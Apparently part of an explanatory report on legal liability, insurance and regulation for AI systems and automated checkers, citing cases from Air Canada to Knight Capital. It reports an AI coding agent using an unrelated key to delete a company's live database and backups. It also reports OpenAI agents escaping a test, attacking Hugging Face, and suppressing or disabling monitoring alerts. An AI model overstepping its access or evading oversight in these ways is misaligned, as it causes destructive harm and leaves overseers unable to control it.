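A company can also reduce human review in stages as it gathers evidence about its AI. Suppose a company's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor.

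If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the AI's true error rate is probably below 3%, by the same rule of thumb used for seeded tests. If there are none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Both estimates depend on the physician reading each case properly and on later patients resembling the early ones. A single error in the first 100 would raise the limit to nearly 5%, so the scheme should give the number of errors as much weight as the number of patients. It should also restore full review when errors exceed a set level or the company changes the model.

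The bank would need much larger numbers, because it makes 500 decisions in about an hour. It could require several hundred reviewed decisions for each type of applicant before relaxing the checks on that type, and keep full review for the other types.

A weekly sample might also be too small to reveal that a system has got worse. If the bank's reviewers read 100 passed files a week, they would find an error about once every five weeks. If the checker then began to miss 100 errors a day instead of 20, they would find about one a week, and they would need roughly a month to be confident that something had changed. By then, the bank would have sent out about 2,000 wrong decisions.

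## Who pays when an AI checker misses a harm?

If the bank's checker gets worse and 2,000 wrong decisions go out before anyone notices, some of the people affected will want compensation. They can't get it from the working AI or the checker, because neither is a legal person that can own money or appear in court. They have to find a person or company that is liable, and what they must prove depends on the kind of claim.

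Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha and colleagues note. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for another company too.

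### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

A company has a weak defence if it argues that nobody could have predicted what its AI would do. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and Blycha and colleagues point out that the exact way it happened doesn't matter. In their view, deployers ought to know from published incidents that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions.

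What counts as reasonable care depends partly on what more care would have cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

A second checker would cut the bank's missed errors from 20 to about 7 a day. If a missed error costs someone €500 on average, that would prevent about €6,500 of harm a day. It would also add about eight hours of review a day, which would cost €400 at €50 an hour. So under Hand's formula, the bank is negligent if it doesn't buy the second checker, unless the software costs more than about €6,000 a day. Few courts do this calculation explicitly, but many weigh the same factors.

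Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose a plumber whom the bank wrongly refused can show that a careful bank would have used a better checker. He also has to show that the better checker would have caught the error in his file. If the bank's checker misses a share m of errors, the better one misses a smaller share m′, and the better one catches everything the worse one does, the chance that it would have caught a given missed error is

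1 − m′/m.

In England and the United States, a claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the chance that the better checker would have caught the error must exceed 50%. If the bank's checker misses 10% of errors and the better one would miss 6%, that chance is only 40%, and on the statistics alone the plumber loses even though the bank was careless. If the better one would miss 4%, the chance is 60% and he wins. But he may not need statistics, because an expert can run his file through the better checker and see whether it catches the error. That kind of test is impossible with a human reviewer who was tired on a particular afternoon.

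The plumber's bigger problem is that he has lost only money. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for financial loss when there is no physical injury or property damage. English courts, for example, usually require that the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A bank may not have done so, because it is mostly protecting its own money when it decides whether to lend.

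### Liability for employees and agents

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job. If a nurse carelessly ignores an alarm on an infusion pump, the injured patient can claim from the hospital without showing that it trained or supervised her badly.

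If the hospital replaces the nurse's check with an AI checker, the patient may lose this route. Software cannot be negligent in law, so if it misses the same alarm, the hospital has no employee's negligence to pay for. The patient has to prove that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or using the checker. A company can therefore reduce its liability by automating a check, even if the machine makes the same mistake the person would have made. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed closing this gap by making companies liable for autonomous technology as they would be for a human helper doing the same job. The EU has not adopted such a general rule.

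The maker of the software can also be an agent in the legal sense, a party that acts on someone else's behalf. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none. He sued Workday, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, in *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he alleged that they had given Workday the job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished that role from the role of software that simply applies criteria the employer has set.

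In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but the rulings make it harder for a software company to argue that only its customers can be liable. The maker of the bank's checker might face a similar claim if the checker's result determines the outcome of an application. A claim is less likely if the checker only adds up the applicant's debts.

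### When the user should have been watching

When an automated product causes harm, its maker often blames the person who was supposed to supervise it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

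In *Benavides v Tesla*, a Miami jury found in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, was 67% responsible. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee's inattention reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not free Tesla from liability.

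Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The cut would reduce the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general mainly argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

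### The EU's new product liability rules

In product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software, including AI. It replaces rules from 1985, under which it was unclear whether software was a product. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

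Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so for some years two patients with the same injury could have different rights depending on when the manufacturer put the device on the market.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, whether it keeps learning after sale, and how connected products might affect it.

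An injured person usually can't see inside the software, so the directive helps her in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Courts must also presume some things in her favour unless the manufacturer disproves them. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which a court presumes a defect:

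- the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- it obviously malfunctions in normal use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It can cover the defect, the causal link or both, but the claimant must still show that what she alleges is likely.

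The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that these rules protect only natural persons. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for professional data or property used exclusively for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves justify a claim. So the plumber can't use the directive to recover the cost of a wrongful refusal, however bad the bank's checker was.

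### When is a checker a defective component?

Suppose an AI sets the dose on a patient's infusion pump, and an AI checker from another company reviews each dose before the pump delivers it. The first AI sets ten times the right dose, the checker approves it, and the patient suffers brain damage.

If the pump's manufacturer built the checker into the pump, the checker is a component. The manufacturer is liable for the defective pump, and the checker's maker is also liable if a defect in the checker made the pump defective. The patient can then claim the full amount from either. If the hospital bought the checker and connected it without the manufacturer's consent, the pump's manufacturer isn't liable for it as a component. But the patient can still claim from the checker's maker, because software is itself a product. The hospital might also be liable as a manufacturer if connecting the checker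 substantially modified the pump.

It is less clear whether a checker is defective just because it missed something. Every checker misses some errors, and the maker of this one may have stated a 10% miss rate. However, Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider, for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. Like a smoke alarm, a checker fits that description, which makes it easier to challenge as defective than most software. But such a failure is one factor among several, and a court could still decide that nobody was entitled to expect perfection.

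A patient could strengthen her case with evidence about the software version as a whole. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective even if nobody had found a fault in a particular one. Every copy of a version of an AI checker runs the same model, so if tests show that the version misses far more tenfold overdoses than it should, she could argue that all copies are defective.

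The checker's maker has a defence if the defect came from the pump's design or from the pump manufacturer's instructions. For example, the manufacturer may have told the maker to set the checker's sensitivity low because hospitals complained about false alarms. The patient would then have to rely on her claim against the manufacturer.

Neither company benefits much if a nurse was also careless. Under the directive, when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. If this rule had applied in the *Benavides* case, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, although European courts would be unlikely to add punitive damages.

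The European Commission had planned a second law for claims outside product liability. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor has been proposed. A claimant who relies on negligence, such as a patient suing a hospital, must therefore prove fault and causation under national rules written mostly for human conduct.

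The issue came up again after AI agents caused harm during testing, before they were on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal.

### Data protection and discrimination

The plumber's best claim is probably under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation if a breach of the regulation caused damage, including distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the person must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage can be minor. Once the plumber proves a breach and the damage it caused, the bank has to prove that it was not in any way responsible.

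The applicant first has to show that the bank breached the GDPR, which doesn't guarantee that lending decisions are right. If the bank could validly rely on the contract exception to automate its decisions, used accurate data and offered him a human review, a refusal that its AI checker wrongly passed may not be a breach. If the bank had no valid exception, or ignored his request for a review, he has a much better case.

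He also has to show that the breach caused his loss. Suppose he borrowed €200,000 elsewhere at an interest rate one percentage point higher, which cost him about €2,000 extra in the first year. If the breach was the lack of a human reviewer, and any human reviewer would also have refused him, the breach didn't cause the extra interest.

Discrimination claims differ because the burden of proof can shift to the bank. EU law prohibits discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in services such as lending, and national laws often protect further groups. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove that there was none. Discrimination can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is also unlawful unless the bank can justify it.

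Suppose the bank refused 150 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men with similar finances. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the figures would be good evidence of discrimination, even though a checker had passed all 250 refusals. But the bank holds the figures. In a 2012 case about a job application, the Court of Justice decided that a rejected applicant had no right to such information, but that a court could take into account a refusal to provide any.

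Self-employment isn't a protected characteristic under these EU laws. The plumber would need to show that the bank's treatment of self-employed people put a protected group, such as people of a particular ethnic origin, at a disadvantage.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies often agree by contract who bears a loss. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from an AI agent. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over the past year. If a bank pays €200,000 a year for an AI checker on those terms, and a fault in the checker costs the bank €3 million, it can recover at most €200,000 from the supplier.

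Even that requires the maker to have broken a promise. If the maker promised a 10% miss rate and the checker's rate was 10%, the bank has no claim for the 20 errors a day. The claim would also depend on whether the promise referred to the maker's test files or the bank's own.

An accident at PocketOS, a small software company that serves car rental businesses, shows how many contracts can be involved. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, gave an AI coding agent a routine task on 24 April 2026. The agent had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting some stored data. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds. Rental businesses lost reservations and new customer sign-ups.

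The agent came from the company Cursor and ran on a model from Anthropic. A third company, Railway, stored the data. Each of these companies, and PocketOS itself, could blame another. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and he described his setup as "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". Cursor could say that Anthropic's model chose the action, and Anthropic could say that it didn't decide what the agent could reach. Railway could say that the command arrived with a valid key. Crane could reply that Railway's system gave that key the power to delete everything and asked for no confirmation.

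The rental businesses would probably claim first from PocketOS, because their contract was with that company. PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from Cursor and Railway, subject to their terms, but it might have no contract with Anthropic. The EU's product liability rules wouldn't help any of these businesses, since they are not natural persons and used the data for work. If PocketOS had also bought an AI checker that approved the deletion, it could have tried to claim from the checker's supplier too, but that supplier's terms would have been another obstacle.

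A company can't use contract terms to avoid all liability. Under EU law, unfair terms in consumer contracts don't bind the consumer, and the new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person.

The plumber and the patient therefore have quite different prospects:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | The refused plumber | The injured patient |
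|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a recoverable kind of harm | Difficult, since he lost only money | Possible against the hospital or either manufacturer |
| Employer's liability | A legal wrong by an employee | Only if a reviewer mishandled his file, and still difficult for lost money | Possible if a nurse was careless |
| Product liability | A defect that caused injury or other covered damage | Not for his financial loss | Usually the best route |
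| Data protection | A breach of the GDPR that caused damage | Usually the best route, if there was a breach | Only if misuse of her data caused harm |
| Discrimination | Facts that suggest unequal treatment | Only if he can show a link to a protected characteristic | Only if the pump worked worse for a protected group |
| Contract | A broken promise | Unlikely, since the bank never agreed to lend | Possible against a private hospital |

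### Does installing a checker lower liability?

In a negligence case, a checker is useful evidence of care if the company chose it sensibly, tested it and fixed the problems it revealed. It can also be evidence that the company knew the AI being checked made harmful mistakes, because it would otherwise have had little reason to buy a checker. I think the evidence of care usually carries more weight. A bank that lets an AI decide 10,000 loans a day can't credibly claim that it never expected errors, so buying a checker reveals little that a court wouldn't assume anyway.

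Leaving out an AI checker will also become harder to defend. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked reliable radios, which would have brought them a weather warning. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI checkers are already more common among coding agents than radios were among tugs.

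The danger for a company lies in ignoring its checker's warnings. Suppose the bank's software automatically releases escalated refusals that nobody has reviewed within two days. An applicant wrongly refused this way can show that the checker flagged the mistake and the bank sent the letter anyway. Without the checker, she would have had to argue that the bank should have noticed the mistake.

A company might avoid measuring its checker's miss rate so that claimants have no record to find, but this is risky because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew. In American federal courts, a claimant can't use a safeguard added after an accident as proof that the company was negligent, but this rule doesn't cover what the company knew before the accident.

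Care matters much less in product liability. A pump manufacturer that spent millions testing its checker is still liable if the pump was defective, although it benefits if the checker prevents injuries. In an American case, evidence of care could also help the manufacturer avoid punitive damages.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July. The company's AI agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The case will test whether inadequate monitoring of an AI system is unlawful even if no injured person sues.

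The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

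California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, return money it improperly obtained, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

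The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled user, and there were a million, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. The orders to change its practices may well matter more to OpenAI than the money.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing further problems. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking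 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta could win without a court deciding whether the law required OpenAI to monitor its tests. If OpenAI told customers that it watched its tests constantly and it did not, that could be deceptive even if the law required no monitoring. A company that had promised nothing would not be exposed to that claim. The nuisance and unfair practices claims raise the question of monitoring more directly, because under them Bonta can argue that running such tests without adequate monitoring endangered the public, whatever OpenAI had said.

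A court that agreed would have to decide how much monitoring is adequate. OpenAI's point about other labs will be relevant, both as evidence that the problem is hard to avoid and as evidence that OpenAI knew about it. Boone also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company can hardly cite a checker as proof of control if an agent can switch it off.

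Bonta took the same position on software as the tribunal in *Moffatt*. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI's published reply doesn't claim that the agents are responsible, so the dispute is about what the company should have done.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its AI systems. It asks for court orders, not damages. Unlike Bonta, private groups must show that the practices cost them money or property.

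### Should companies pay even if they were careful?

If the bank chose and tested its checker carefully, the 20 people a day affected by errors the checker missed get nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay them all, however careful it was. At €500 each, that is €10,000 a day.

One argument for strict liability is that it leaves the decision about precautions to the party that knows most. If the bank had to pay for every missed error, it would compare the cost of a second checker with the €6,500 a day it would save, and no court would need to work out what a careful bank would have done. In theory a negligence rule produces the same precautions, but only if courts can tell which ones were worth taking, which is difficult with software that even its makers don't fully understand.

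Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its AI. A careful bank that grows from 10,000 applications a day to 100,000 will miss about 200 errors a day instead of 20. Under negligence it still owes nothing, so it has no reason to consider the extra 180 people when deciding whether to grow. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980.

A third argument is about fairness to claimants. If a hospital would have been liable for a person's careless mistake, a patient shouldn't lose her compensation because the hospital gave the same task to a machine.

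The best argument against strict liability is that it can favour worse systems. Suppose loan officers make 100 errors a day, 10 of which applicants can prove were careless, while the AI and its checker let through 20 errors. If the bank has to pay for every AI error but only for provably careless human ones, it pays 20 people when it uses the AI and 10 when it uses loan officers, although the loan officers make five times as many errors. The bank would easily save more in wages than it paid in extra claims, but in medicine, where a single claim can run into millions, the savings might not be enough. Legislators could avoid the problem by applying the same rule to human and machine decisions, but that would be a far bigger change.

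Strict liability also works better for injuries than for decisions. A tenfold overdose is clearly a harm. But paying the 20 applicants automatically would require someone to decide which refusals were wrong, and that is often the point in dispute.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury, but the proposal never became law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members were still divided in October over bringing back liability rules for AI. One Green member answered concerns about innovation by pointing out that nobody describes an exploding phone charger as innovative.

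Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has argued both for and against holding companies liable. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users, alleging negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. His complaint also seeks to make Altman personally liable. The following month, Uthmeier was among the three attorneys general who asked the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla. The two positions can be consistent, since the Tesla brief is largely about the size of punitive damages, but they show how much the argument over liability depends on who the defendant is.

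### Who would insure it?

Liability only helps victims if somebody can pay. A small company that makes a checker for 500 banks could go bankrupt after one bad week. If it has only €2 million, the prospect of owing €1 billion won't make it more careful than the prospect of owing €10 million.

Insurance deals with part of this problem. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out which piece of software failed. A similar rule for AI checkers would leave the bank's insurer to argue with the two software companies.

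Insurers can also make companies more careful. Before covering a hospital, an insurer could ask how many dangerous doses the hospital's AI checker misses, and charge more if nobody has tested it. The customer usually still pays part of each loss, so it has a reason to avoid claims.

But insurers have been withdrawing from some of these risks. Bauer cites exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. He models promises to pay if a human fallback fails. In the model, if insurance coverage falls far enough for long enough, courts can end up enforcing only compensation for actual loss, even after the coverage returns. An exclusion of only one period does no lasting damage in the model.

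Blycha and colleagues argue that if legislators impose strict liability before companies have practical ways to manage and insure their exposure, the size of the risk will discourage companies from using AI agents at all.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers can have the same accident at once. Suppose 500 banks each have a 1% chance of losing €10 million in a year because their checker fails. The insurer pays five claims a year on average, or €50 million. If the failures are independent, there is only about a 3% chance of ten or more claims, so the insurer can set a price and keep a modest reserve. If all 500 banks use the same checker and a fault affects them all together, the average is still €50 million, but there is a 1% chance of a €5 billion bill. The insurer then has to hold far more money in reserve or refuse to cover so many customers of one supplier.

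The most extreme harms may be too expensive for anyone to cover in full. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's November registration statement, in which the company warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Many countries already have rules for nuclear accidents that could exceed what insurers can cover. The operator of a nuclear power station is strictly liable, usually up to a cap, and must carry insurance, while the state may pay some of the rest. This arrangement tells victims whom to claim from, but it leaves taxpayers with part of a risk they didn't choose.

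## What does financial regulation show about automated controls?

Compensation and insurance deal with harm after it has happened, but stock-trading regulators also require firms to run certain checks beforehand. Since 2011, any US broker connected to a stock exchange has needed automated controls that test each order before it is sent. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the law, so people remain accountable for the automated checks.

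### A limit before every order

Some brokers used to let large customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. If a customer's program malfunctioned, the broker was responsible for orders it had never seen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule also covers trades a broker makes for itself.

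The broker starts by setting limits. It decides how much credit each customer may use, how much capital the whole firm may put at risk, and which prices and order sizes are plausible.

Software then applies the limits before an order reaches the exchange. It has to block orders that would take the customer or the firm over its limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. If a customer with a $10 million limit has used $9.8 million and sends an order for $300,000, the software blocks it, even if the customer has enough money to pay for it.

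The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can buy the software from another company, but only the broker may adjust the limits. A narrow exception covers some controls that enforce trading rules. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker could hand these controls to a client by contract only if the client was also a broker, was better placed to run them and wasn't trading for its own account.

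Finally, the broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of faulty trading cost it more than $460 million. The SEC reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

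Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these out until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and never retested the function. After that, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything activated it.

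In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

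Seven servers handled the day's orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent out millions of orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

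The orders produced 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. A person who took one second to check each trade would have needed more than 1,100 hours. The rule therefore can't rely on a person to approve orders, so people have to set the limits and test the software beforehand.

### Which controls failed

Knight did have controls, but none of them stopped the router.

| Control | What Knight had | Why the orders continued |
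|---|---|---|
| Order checks | Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The router created the faulty orders after these checks |
| Price limit | A cap of 9.5% above or below the market price | It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which customers had sent before the market opened |
| Position limit | $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing blocked new orders when the account went over the limit |
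| Monitoring | A screen that showed the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Shutdown | Technology staff working on the fault | They had no guidance on when to disconnect the router |

The most important gap in Knight's controls was at the last point before orders reached the exchange. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which only required counting them.

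Knight's position limit is an example of nominal control without a human overseer. The limit was set at $2 million, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed the limit within the first second. If software had shut off the router at that point, a loss in the same proportion to the positions would have been about $140,000.

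Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the account held shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They lacked both this information and the instructions they needed to stop the problem.

Knight had also reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. The first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just to confirm that it existed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

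### Who answered for the failure

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The $12 million was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the company, so the loss was probably the bigger deterrent.

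The SEC brought the case against the company alone. It pointed out that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the failure, and it didn't treat the technician who missed a server as the main problem.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The chief executive hadn't noticed the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the error was unintentional but still counted it as a violation by the company. The certification process did not reveal the missing control, and it led to no case against any of the nine people who signed.

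Setting limits remains difficult. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA still finds firms that set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds or can't document why their thresholds are reasonable.

### The EU's rules on trading algorithms

Since January 2018, the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has set detailed rules for how firms develop and change trading algorithms and for the limits on their orders.

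Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test the algorithm outside the live market using a defined method. A person chosen by senior management must also authorise the deployment or update. The firm must initially limit a new algorithm's trading, for instance by capping the number of products it trades and the size of its positions.

Once the algorithm is running, its orders pass through automatic price and size limits. Another control counts how many times a strategy has repeated and, at a set number, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

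Every year the firm must assess its systems and controls. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any problems identified in the report. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

These rules address much of what went wrong at Knight. The repetition control would probably have disabled the router early on, and limits on newly deployed code would have reduced the loss. The kill function would have helped less, because it can't reverse completed trades, just as a button that halts the bank's letters can't recall those already sent.

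EU firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order. The United States regulates the designers more directly. Under a rule the SEC approved in 2016, people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies for a brokerage firm must register with FINRA, but the bank employee who sets the checker's sensitivity does not have to.

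### The UK's named managers

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps they may "reasonably be expected to take", in the words of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, to prevent or stop the breach.

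The regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that a manager was responsible for the area where the breach happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who took reasonable steps therefore has a defence even if the firm is liable.

A manager can be held personally responsible for how a bank handles the risks of another company's technology. In April 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the risks of relying on its supplier. A manager who accepted an AI checker based on its maker's advertised miss rate could be in a similar position.

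A British regulator could have asked the responsible manager at Knight what they did after the $7.5 million loss in 2011 to find similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC asked the same question about the company.

The UK is changing the regime. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* aims to let firms manage risks more flexibly while "maintaining strong accountability standards".

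### What regulators have said about AI agents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance. His report came out in July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), Mills found the Senior Managers Regime generally robust where AI supports human decisions, but asked how to apply the rules as AI becomes more autonomous. Health & Protection quotes him describing a framework designed for "decisions made by people, approved by people".

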